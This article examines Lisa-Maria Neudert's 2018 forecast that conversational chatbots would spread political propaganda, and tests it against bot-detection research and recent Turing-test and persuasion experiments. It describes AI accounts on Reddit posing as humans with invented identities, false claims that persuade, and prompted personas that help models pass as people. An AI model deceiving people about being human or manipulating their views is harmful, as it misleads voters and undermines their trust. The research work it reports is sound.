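# Lisa-Maria Neudert's 2018 warning that AI chatbots could sway elections

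## What Neudert argued in 2018

*Future elections may be swayed by intelligent, weaponized chatbots* is an essay by Lisa-Maria Neudert, then a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute. MIT Technology Review published it on 24 August 2018, in its September/October issue. Neudert's main claim was that the crude automated accounts then spreading propaganda on social media would give way to programs that could hold a conversation, pass as human and tailor their propaganda to the person they were talking to.

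Neudert wrote as a researcher on Oxford's Computational Propaganda Project, which studies the use of algorithms, automation and large data sets to manipulate public opinion. The Oxford Internet Institute lists her as co-principal investigator for the project's research on Europe and as secretary to a university commission on elections and technology. In 2017 VICE published a guide to the kinds of political bot that she had written with other specialists. Two years after the essay, she became secretary to a second body, the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, which advises governments on their own use of AI. She later co-founded the company Pattrn Analytics and Intelligence, where she is chief operating officer, according to the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE).

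Writers of the time mixed up several terms. A bot is a program that carries out a task automatically, such as maintaining a network or posting a newspaper's latest stories. A political bot runs social-media accounts to push a political message, usually while posing as ordinary users. A chatbot holds a conversation in ordinary language, whether or not it discloses that it is a machine. According to Neudert, hardly any political bots in 2018 were chatbots, though press coverage could give the opposite impression. The Oxford Internet Institute's *As Artificial Intelligence Evolves, So Does Its Criminal Potential* (2016) reproduces a New York Times passage that described governments and campaigns as already "using chatbot technology widely for political propaganda".

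### The reasoning

Neudert first explained that the old bots had worked mostly because of their numbers and had not needed any skill with language. One operator could run many fake accounts and flood a discussion with posts and replies that drowned out real users. The accounts could also like, share and follow. A platform's ranking software treats these actions as signs of popularity and shows the post to more people, so bots could also spread extremist views that real users had posted.

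By 2018, defences against bots were catching up. Twitter had taken down tens of millions of suspicious accounts that year, including bots. Detection software had improved, and users had learned to spot bots by signs such as an odd rhythm of tweeting or the profile picture. Most bots could only answer keywords with stock replies, which rarely suited the conversation. Neudert accepted that this was progress, but the defences worked because bots were crude, and she expected them to become less so.

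Neudert based her warning on progress in natural-language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. It was the technology behind Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana. She admitted that such interfaces were "still bumpy", but they were improving, and the rewards for decoding human language were large enough to keep companies working on it whatever propagandists did. A bot able to follow context and intent could stay in a conversation for longer without being recognised as a bot.

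Neudert described two routes by which the technology could get from Amazon to a propagandist. One was the API, or application programming interface, through which outside developers can send requests to a company's software and build on it. For example, a bank that wants to automate its customer calls can send recordings or transcripts to a technology company's API, where software processes the language and returns data that can trigger a command. In return, the technology company gets a large supply of real conversations with which to improve its algorithms. The other route was open-source code, which almost every major technology company offered and which developers could adapt for their own products. Almost anyone could use either route, including people who build political bots.

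This is the weakest step in the argument as Neudert laid it out. The API in her example turns human language into something a machine can act on, but it doesn't compose a reply. A propagandist could have used such a service to recognise that someone was complaining about immigration, but would still have had to write the bot's answers in advance. Eloquent replies came with the large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. LLMs are the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Neudert does not mention them. She was extrapolating from voice assistants and customer-service bots, and she expected fluent conversation but didn't say what kind of system would produce it.

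Neudert conceded that building a bot with state-of-the-art language skills still required substantial expertise, computing power and training data. But she thought political parties and governments could afford this, as by her figure they had spent more than half a billion dollars on social-media manipulation since 2010.

### Six predictions

The forecast contains six predictions. They require the technology to do very different things, and any one could come true while the others failed.

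- Disguise: propaganda bots will pose as human users in comment sections, group chats and message boards, whereas commercial chatbots openly declare that they are automated.
- Private approach: the bots will seek out susceptible people and contact them over private chat channels.
- Tailoring: they will analyse a user's data and fit the propaganda to that person.
- Persuasion: they will counter arguments in conversation and point people towards extremist views.
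- Harassment: they will go after influential people and political dissidents with scripted hate speech and spam, and will report their posts as abusive to get their accounts shut down.
- Supply: technology companies will provide the tools for all this without meaning to.

Harassment hardly depends on the rest of the argument, because the old kind of bot could send scripted insults and report posts without any grasp of conversation. The accusation that bots threatened activists was already familiar when VICE published its guide. Neudert added that bots would target a few people who matter instead of everyone at once. Unlike the other five, she presented supply as already under way in 2018, writing that tech companies "are unwittingly teaching propaganda to talk".

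Neudert predicted that chatbots would approach susceptible users privately, tailor messages to them and argue with them. She doesn't explain how a bot would recognise a susceptible user or where it would get that user's data. A bot could also argue with people without changing their minds, and she gives no evidence on whether it would persuade them.

Neudert was careful about timing, and any test of her forecast has to respect her hedges. She described bots that join online conversations as if they were people, but wrote that this "isn't happening yet" and that bots versed in human language "remain outliers for now". She wrote that "in a few years" conversational bots "might" approach people privately, but that there was "still a long way to go" before a bot could pass as human in a one-to-one conversation.

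Nearly all of these hedges concern when the developments will happen rather than whether they will. The "might" applies only to the sentence on private approaches. In the following sentences, on tailored propaganda, extremist views and harassment, Neudert switches to "will". Near the end she writes that as the algorithms evolve "those capabilities will emerge", and that AI techniques will "inevitably" go beyond the uses their makers intended.

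Two of the hedges are also hard to reconcile. Neudert expected bots to chat privately with their targets within a few years, but they couldn't yet pass as human in one-to-one conversation. Perhaps she thought the technology would improve enough in that time. Or perhaps she had in mind short exchanges, in which a bot only has to get through half a dozen messages before sending a link. She doesn't specify which in the essay, and the difference matters because short exchanges would require much less advanced technology.

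The claim that chatbots may sway elections appears in the headline, and magazine headlines are often written by editors. Neudert opens by warning that democracy may be about to lose an arms race against propaganda bots. Below the headline, though, the word "election" appears only once, in a reference to Russian interference in the 2016 American vote, and the word "voter" never appears. She forecasts methods but doesn't estimate how many votes they might shift or discuss how anyone would measure that. Judging whether the headline was right therefore requires a kind of evidence that the essay never discusses.

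### How people took it at the time

Within months of the warning, on 18 November 2018, the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, ran a long feature by Tim Adams on how to tell people from chatbots online. The Taipei Times (2018) reprinted part of it ten days later, including a passage that quotes Neudert on private approaches and customised propaganda. Adams changed her timing slightly, from "in a few years" to "the near future".

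Adams was more skeptical than Neudert about the technology. He thought a truly conversational chatbot, one that could pick up tone and follow a discussion, was "still a long way off". The newest ones could answer direct questions or interrupt a debate, but they lost coherence when the subject changed. He thought short bursts of plausible dialogue that followed a set narrative might come soon. Neudert was also cautious about one-to-one conversation, so the two disagreed less than it seems, and short bursts could be enough for Disguise in a busy comment thread. Adams also gave a motive for hiding that a bot is a bot, which Neudert had left unstated. *Can you tell whether you are talking to a human or a chatbot?* (2018), a summary of his feature, highlights the point that people tend to trust other human voices. If so, people may trust a bot more when they don't know it is one.

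The feature also describes what commercial chatbots could do in 2018. Adams pointed to companies that were already selling technology close to what Neudert described, for ordinary marketing. Chatfuel had enabled thousands of organisations, including the British Labour Party, to build chatbots for Facebook's Messenger service. Spectrm, a Berlin firm, had made them for CNN and Red Bull. Its co-founder Max Koziolek told Adams that a bot on a specialist subject could soon handle 85 per cent of queries, but that the many unexpected questions took a long time to get right. A Spectrm bot that advised people on the morning-after pill understood 75 per cent of what they wrote, and Koziolek expected nearly 100 per cent within a year. He remarked that a bot answering questions about Red Bull hardly needs to know who is chancellor of Germany. A propaganda bot would need that broader knowledge, which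 commercial bots still lacked, although they could already talk to people privately and in a friendly manner.

Jamie Susskind, a lawyer, gave a similar warning in the New York Times in *Chatbots Are a Danger to Democracy*. The essay appeared on 4 December 2018, according to the First Amendment Coalition, an American free-speech group. Susskind described chatbots that "masquerade as humans and try to hijack the political process", and he went further than Neudert by treating the danger as present. He wrote that chatbots had started an estimated 60 per cent of the online chatter about the "caravan" of Central American migrants before that year's midterm elections, and had produced around a fifth of all tweets about the 2016 presidential election.

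Susskind's own examples don't show that the shift Neudert predicted had begun. When he asked Mitsuku, an award-winning chatbot, about the midterms, it replied that it had never heard of them. He acknowledged that most political bots were just as crude and could only repeat slogans. After the Saudi columnist Jamal Khashoggi disappeared, 250,000 tweets in a single day repeated one Arabic slogan of trust in the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. If bots sent most of those tweets, as Susskind believed, they were using what Neudert called the old method, and nobody was having a conversation with them. His figures measure only the volume of automated posting.

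The two also differ over remedies. Susskind suggested that platforms limit how many contributions a bot may make per day and how often it may respond to a particular person, and that moderator bots challenge suspect information and ask for sources. Neudert mentioned that regulators had proposed bot bans and transparency rules, but she recommended nothing herself. A daily limit would hamper large groups of accounts that post slogans, but it would do less against the kind of bot she forecast, which would talk to people privately and over time. Koziolek told Adams that he wouldn't send a customer more than two messages a day anyway, because more would feel intrusive.

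### Neudert's later work

Neudert's published work since 2018 has dealt mainly with governments and technology companies. When the commission on AI and good governance began work in July 2020, the Oxford Internet Institute's *New Commission to Address AI and Good Governance in Public Policy* (2020) quoted her on the "concern about the impact of AI systems on democracy". The concern was that governments adopting AI for public services might deepen social inequalities and lose political accountability. It did not extend to chatbots that talk to voters. The Oxford Internet Institute lists her current field as platform regulation, with a focus on AI, content moderation and disinformation.

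In *Regulatory capacity capture* (December 2023), Neudert examined Britain's new online safety regime and concluded that its success would depend on the government's capacity to enforce it. Her doctoral thesis, *A Decade of Regulating Tech Giants* (2025), draws on 93 interviews and 103 policy texts to compare how Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States have regulated platforms since 2016. She finds that states have formal authority but often lack the information and expertise to use it alone, so they end up relying on the companies they are trying to regulate.

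The thesis is loosely connected to Supply, since it concerns what a state can require of companies whose products cause harm. In its opening chapter, Neudert lists deepfakes, "rogue AI systems" and opaque political campaigning among the safety threats that have drawn regulators' attention, but she does not return to the conversational propaganda bot there. Any public statement by her on whether LLMs confirm what she wrote in 2018 is hard to find.

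## What was known about political bots when she wrote

In her 2018 essay, Neudert based her forecast on the claim that existing bots were among the most effective means of spreading extremist views online. She expected cleverer ones to do more damage. Her own research on Germany, published in 2017, gives that claim rather weak support.

### How the bots worked

Political bots in the 2010s were usually short scripts that scanned for a keyword or hashtag and posted a stock reply. Operators tended to run many bot accounts together as a botnet, so that their combined likes and reposts would raise a message in the platform's rankings and expose it to people who did not follow any of the bots.

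Operators had found other uses for these scripts by 2018. *Challenging Truth and Trust* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2018) catalogued social-media manipulation by governments and political parties in 48 countries, mostly from news reports. Bradshaw and Howard found automated accounts in 38 of the countries, usually on Twitter, where automation was easy. Some bots inflated a politician's following or repeated chosen keywords until a topic trended. Others reported genuine posts as abusive in such numbers that the platform automatically hid them until a moderator could review them. Bradshaw and Howard found false mass reporting, by bots or people, in Armenia, China, Ecuador and Russia, so part of the harassment that Neudert predicted had already begun.

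People handled any real conversation in these campaigns. Human operators ran fake accounts in 33 of the countries, and teams of commentators argued with genuine users on forums, blogs and news sites. In nine countries Bradshaw and Howard also found "cyborg" accounts, where software posted in bulk and a person stepped in to make the account look real. Neudert doesn't mention the commentators, but they are better evidence for her forecast than the crude bots. Governments were already using people to argue with strangers online, and a bot that could converse would make the same work much cheaper.

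### Neudert's German studies

Outside researchers can't see who or what is running a Twitter account, so the Oxford project inferred automation from how often an account posted. It collected tweets with selected political hashtags and classified an account as highly automated if it averaged at least 50 such tweets a day.

Neudert, Kollanyi and Howard (2017), in *Junk News and Bots during the German Federal Presidency Election*, applied this rule to the vote of February 2017, in which a special assembly, and not the public, chose the president. They collected 121,582 tweets over three days. Only 22 accounts passed the threshold, and these posted 5,962 tweets, or 4.9 per cent of the total. (In their next study the same researchers give the February share as 5.7 per cent and don't explain the difference.)

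The parliamentary election that September was a better test, because the public voted in it. Neudert, Kollanyi and Howard (2017) gathered 984,713 tweets from 149,573 users between 1 and 10 September for *Junk News and Bots during the German Parliamentary Election*. This time 92 accounts passed the threshold. They posted 73,012 tweets, or 7.4 per cent of the traffic, at a rate of nearly 80 tweets per account per day. The share was highest, at 15 per cent, among tweets with hashtags linked to the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). The researchers judged the impact of political bots "minor overall" and the level of automation among the lowest they had found in any democracy. Neudert told PRI's The World (2017), an American radio programme, that "in Germany, we had very few bots", and that bots had played a bigger role in the United States.

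In the February study, Neudert and colleagues acknowledged that the posting threshold misses bots that post less often and catches some people who use scheduling software. The true share of bot traffic in September was therefore even lower than 7.4 per cent if some of the 92 accounts belonged to enthusiasts, or higher by an unknown amount if the count missed slower bots.

The data also don't fully support two of the conclusions. Neudert and colleagues wrote that most of the bots worked in the AfD's favour, but they had only counted tweets with AfD hashtags, which the party's opponents also use. They had themselves warned in February that hashtags are weak evidence of a user's sympathies. The "minor impact" they reported was a minor share of posts, since they did not measure how many people read or believed the tweets. The project published both studies as quick memos without peer review.

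*The Bots That Are Changing Politics* (DiResta, Little and colleagues, 2017), a guide Neudert co-wrote, was published six weeks after the September study and was much more alarming. It called bots and other fake accounts "a dominant new force in public discourse". The guide grew out of a meeting in June, before she had the September data, and it covered bots worldwide. Her 2018 essay also looks beyond Germany, and she could consistently find few bots in one country and worry about the rest. But she had led the work on Germany herself, and the essay doesn't mention that she had found so few bots there.

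### What she told the Bundestag

Neudert was far more cautious in April 2019, when she gave evidence to the German parliament's committee on digital affairs. In her written statement, *Resilienz von Demokratien im digitalen Zeitalter im Kontext der Europawahl* ("Resilience of democracies in the digital age in the context of the European election"), she said it was almost impossible to tell for certain from public data whether bots were influencing a debate. She therefore called the frequent posters in her studies "amplification accounts", and repeated that Germany had very little of this activity.

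Neudert also warned the committee about other people's figures on bots. The newspaper Die Welt had reported that bots were mobilising against the UN migration pact. Critics doubted the report's credibility, but it had stoked demands for a law requiring bots to be labelled. Neudert urged politicians to question the methods behind such stories. She said even the leading scientific detectors had trouble with false positives, where the software mistakes people for bots.

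In the statement, Neudert repeated the forecast from her essay in half a sentence, with a footnote to the essay. She wrote that detection will stay difficult because bots are growing more complex and will increasingly understand natural language. Her example of the next generation of disinformation was false stories spreading through chat applications such as WhatsApp, Messenger and Discord. That resembles her earlier prediction that bots would approach people privately, but in the statement she didn't say that a machine would be writing the messages.

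### The half-billion dollars and the deleted accounts

Neudert argued in her essay that parties and governments could afford advanced bots, citing more than half a billion dollars spent on social-media manipulation since 2010. The figure comes from Bradshaw and Howard, who defined the spending more broadly than she did, including research and development on psychological operations and, in a few countries, efforts to counter extremism. TribLive, an American news site, made the same qualification in its coverage of the findings and specified that the total included US government programmes against Islamic fundamentalists and other extremists.

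The qualification matters a lot because two countries account for more than half a billion dollars of the known budgets. Bradshaw and Howard list three American programmes totalling $452 million and one Israeli item of $100 million. The other entries are far smaller: single contracts of $6 million in Kenya, $2.8 million in Nigeria and $2 million in South Africa, and annual budgets of about $10 million in Russia and the United Arab Emirates. They also write that a few cases had shown "tens of millions of dollars" going on computational propaganda and social-media manipulation. Neudert's claim that a rich government could pay for a bot with advanced language skills is still reasonable, but the half-billion-dollar figure is much weaker evidence about political parties.

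Her other figure, the tens of millions of suspicious accounts that Twitter had taken down that year, is accurate. Fortune (2018) reported that Twitter had suspended 70 million in May and June alone, according to data that the Washington Post obtained and Twitter confirmed. Bloomberg News reported in *Twitter plunges on fear that fake account purge may slow user activity* (2018) that Twitter had also disclosed that its software was identifying 9.9 million potentially spam or automated accounts a week in May, up from 3.2 million the previous September.

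It's possible that very few of these accounts were political, though, because Twitter was looking for spam of every sort. Its finance chief, Ned Segal, said that most of the accounts it removed had been inactive for at least 30 days or had never got past sign-up, as WHYY reported in *Twitter is removing millions of fake followers from users’ lists* (2018). Neudert was careful to write "suspicious accounts, including bots". The number shows that Twitter was removing accounts faster than before, but it doesn't measure how much propaganda voters had been seeing.

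### The dispute over detection

Most academic estimates of the number of bots came instead from Botometer, a tool built at Indiana University that gives each Twitter account a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles known bots. Researchers choose a cutoff and count accounts that score above it as bots. Bessi and Ferrara used Botometer to estimate that bots had posted 19 per cent of tweets about the 2016 American election, which is probably where Susskind got his "around a fifth".

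Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the bot-detection tool Botometer on accounts that they mostly already knew to be human or automated, including American and German politicians and self-declared bots. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. They then simulated a Twitter population in which 15 per cent of accounts were bots and applied a strict cut-off of 0.76, taken from an earlier study. With German politicians as the human accounts, about 76 per cent of the accounts Botometer flagged were people, and it missed about 90 per cent of the bots.

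A bot-detection tool can look accurate in the laboratory and still fail in the field. Of 100,000 accounts in the simulation, 15,000 are bots, and the tool catches roughly 1,500 of them. It mislabels only between 5 and 6 per cent of the people, but there are 85,000 people, so it wrongly flags nearly 5,000 of them, about three for every bot it finds.

Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians might really have automated part of their posting. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom the tool had flagged and found one who had done so, by setting her Facebook posts to also appear on Twitter. They accepted that a newer version of Botometer performed better, and they advised researchers to check its results by hand rather than abandon it.

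Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, checked accounts that Botometer had flagged as bots and found that the tool often mistook people for bots. In April 2018, four months before Neudert's essay, they had found that it labelled 47 per cent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots at the most common cut-off. They also re-examined the main rival to Neudert's German findings, Keller and Klinger's *Social Bots in Election Campaigns* (2019), which had estimated that the share of bots among the Twitter followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1 to 9.9 per cent during the 2017 campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in 2019 with the same cut-off, they got 51.8 per cent. They then inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. In a second sample of 121 flagged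 accounts, from a study of vaccine tweets, they found 116 people and five harmless automated feeds.

Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the whole field was "fundamentally flawed" and that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci, Yang and colleagues argue that this goes too far in their critical review, *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023, revised July 2025). They object that Gallwitz and Kreil judged every method by one tool and kept changing what counted as human, for instance by counting accounts that automatically post news headlines as people. They also point to campaigns in which researchers identified malicious bots and platforms then removed them. Yang and Filippo Menczer, another of the reviewers, have a stake in the matter because they both worked on Botometer. The confirmed removals are still good evidence against the claim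 that malicious bots don't exist, but they don't show that the published percentages are right.

The two camps disagree less about how much is known than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", that researchers have largely neglected to measure what bots achieve, and that there is no scientific consensus on whether bots influence people. The research has also become harder. Twitter, now called X, ended free data access for researchers in 2023, so a team trying to repeat Neudert's German studies could no longer collect the tweets as she did.

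Neudert's studies didn't use Botometer, so its false positives don't affect her numbers. If anything, the criticism of Botometer makes her low estimate for Germany look more sensible than the higher estimates. The criticism is more damaging to the general impression that bots had already overrun political debate, which her essay relied on.

### Effects on voters

Even an accurate count of bots would not show whether they changed anyone's mind. The best evidence on this concerns Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose fake accounts posed as Americans before the 2016 election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the campaign and matched their answers to the posts that appeared in their feeds (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, 2023).

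In the last month before the vote, respondents' feeds contained on average about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most of the Russian posts got there through retweets by ordinary users. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who were likely to back Donald Trump anyway, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

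This seriously weakens the claim that fake accounts decided the election, but it doesn't prove that they had no effect. One per cent of the sample is about 15 people, so the survey provides little evidence about those who saw the most Russian posts. It covers only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content. People wrote many of the agency's posts, so the survey is only indirect evidence about bots. The accounts also posted for whoever happened to be reading, whereas Neudert was worried about a program that would pick out one person and argue with them.

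Eady and colleagues published more than four years after her essay, so she could not have known their result. In 2018 she could document that governments and parties wanted to manipulate opinion online, were spending money on it and were running automated accounts in dozens of countries. She had no measurement of votes changed. She acknowledged to the Bundestag that it was still hard to show how many Germans had seen such propaganda, let alone voted differently because of it, and that only the social networks had the data to find out.

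## Whether chatbots can pass as people and change political views

Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments relevant to three of Neudert's predictions: Disguise, Tailoring and Persuasion. Chatbots can now pass as people in writing and change political opinions, but giving them personal data has made them only slightly more persuasive.

### Passing as human

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of whether a machine can pass as a person in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Judges who can't tell them apart will mistake the machine for the person about half the time.

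Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the test with 126 students and 158 paid online participants, according to Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026). After five minutes of chat, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real people. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 56 per cent of the time, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes it as statistically indistinguishable from the real people.

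Both models needed instructions to pass as human. Jones and Bergen had told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Without that character, the share of conversations in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human fell to 36 per cent, and Llama's fell to 38. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent. A chatbot therefore doesn't pass as human by default, but a propagandist would only have to describe a character for it to play. Judges tended to read spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a real person.

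In a repeat of the test with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 scored 59 per cent and Llama 56. That is good evidence for Disguise, because the judges knew that one of their partners was a machine and were trying to identify it. A voter chatting with a stranger usually has no such warning. But a bot meant to befriend someone would have to pass as a person for days or weeks, which the test doesn't cover.

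Passing as human is harder in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that none of the AI voice systems it tested passed as human to participants who listened to spoken dialogues. Participants who knew AI well identified it with 78.8 per cent accuracy, against 64.2 per cent for those who knew it least. Neudert's forecast was about written conversation, so the results for text matter more here.

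From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran AI accounts that posed as people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's users didn't know they were in an experiment. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

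The team's short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and the account posted it after a delay of around 15 minutes. Some replies were based only on the post. For others, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. A third set came from a model trained on replies that had already earned deltas.

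The researchers reported that no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments. But Reddit's spam filters "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. It is unclear what triggered the filters, but it may have been the pattern of posting rather than the text.

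Between 9 and 18 per cent of the AI comments earned a delta, depending on the method, compared with 3 per cent of human replies. This comparison doesn't reliably measure how much more persuasive the AI was. The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only the 478 that had not later disappeared. If posts disappeared more often when a discussion went badly, the AI rates are too high. The human average also includes hasty replies, while each AI comment was the best of 16. The researchers partly addressed this last problem by comparing the AI with individual users, and its best method outscored 98 per cent of the forum's most successful commenters. But users may award deltas partly out of politeness, and because people on this forum have asked to hear opposing views, they may be easier to persuade than others.

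Some of the accounts also invented life stories, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The claimed experience, rather than the argument, may have persuaded readers, which makes the experiment less useful for measuring how well AI argues. The invented stories also make the experiment more realistic, because a propagandist could use the same trick.

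The deception caused an uproar. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes, but that its decisions weren't binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The team decided not to publish, so the short summary is the only source for its figures.

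### Changing political views

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether a chatbot could change voters' minds during three national election campaigns. More than 2,000 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump during the 2024 campaign. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), that was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

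Shifts among opposition voters reached about 10 points in Canada and Poland, The Star reported in *Studies* (2025). Roughly one in ten respondents there named a different choice when asked how they would vote that day. The largest effect was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. This may be because they had thought less about psychedelics than other participants had about Trump.

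*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots directly with campaign advertisements, which is more precise than using advertisements tested years earlier on different people. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. The chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so some of their larger effect may come from longer exposure to the argument.

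Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants in Britain, some of whom took part several times. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

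| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary volunteers | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | about 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
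| AI | instructions to provide information | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics. In the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then used more facts, but their results improved too little to rule out chance. None of the human persuaders did better than the AI once the researchers accounted for chance.

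The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In Lin's American experiment, about a third of the shift remained after several weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. A campaign would therefore get far more from a conversation shortly before polling day than from one many months earlier. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

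The researchers paid all these volunteers to have the conversation. In the contest with experts, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Someone who gets a political message from a stranger can ignore it, and the experiments did not measure how many people would. Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Facts and personal data

The evidence that tailoring makes chatbots more persuasive is much weaker. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. To personalise the conversations, the researchers told the model what the participant thought and why, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, or had a second model choose replies to suit the person. On average,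 personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point.

Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be persuasive, about five times the gain from personal data. Other research also gives little support to tailoring. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that targeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. On Reddit, replies that used the poster's inferred traits earned deltas 18 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for replies that didn't. The 478 posts were split three ways, so the difference was about two deltas.

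A propagandist might have richer data than these researchers did, such as years of private messages, and could use it to choose whom to contact as well as what to say. The experiments don't test either possibility, but they do support Neudert's emphasis on conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatting with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. In a conversation, people explain their objections, so a bot can respond to them without having data about the person beforehand.

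Claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the contest with human experts, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. When more of the claims were false, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. These are correlations, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether the individual claims persuade people or whether people are simply impressed by a long list.

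The advice to use facts doesn't work for every model, either. Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7 but slightly helped three rival models.

### What a disguised bot gives up

The AI that beat the debaters wrote replies that averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In a private chat, anyone who received several paragraphs instantly would have good reason to suspect a machine.

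Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI that had to write at the debaters' length and speed. It made 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI, and its persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller, level with that of the coached debaters. Participants, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person, rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale than the unrestricted AI.

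A bot that passes as human in a private chat therefore has to give up some of the speed and detail that make AI unusually persuasive. Jones and Bergen's results also suggest this tradeoff, because their judges took ignorance as a sign of humanity, while the most persuasive chatbots give a lot of information.

The loss is fairly modest, though. The slower AI kept about 70 per cent of its effect, which was roughly twice what an ordinary volunteer achieved. The canvassers in the experiment earned £140 an hour, and a propagandist who could get similar or better results from software would hardly mind that an undisguised chatbot was more persuasive. The experiment also allowed at most ten exchanges, so a bot might recover some of the loss by spreading its claims over several days.

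The conflict almost disappears on a public forum, where readers are used to long replies and don't expect them immediately. The Zurich accounts could therefore write at length and wait 15 minutes without looking odd.

It's also less clear than it was in 2018 that a bot needs to pose as a human to be persuasive. Tim Adams had suggested that people trust other humans more, but Lin's participants changed their views while knowing that they were talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive. Posing as a human may matter most for getting a stranger to reply, which the experiments don't test because they pay people to talk.

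### From opinions to actions

Elections depend on what people do, and changing people's opinions does not reliably change their behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

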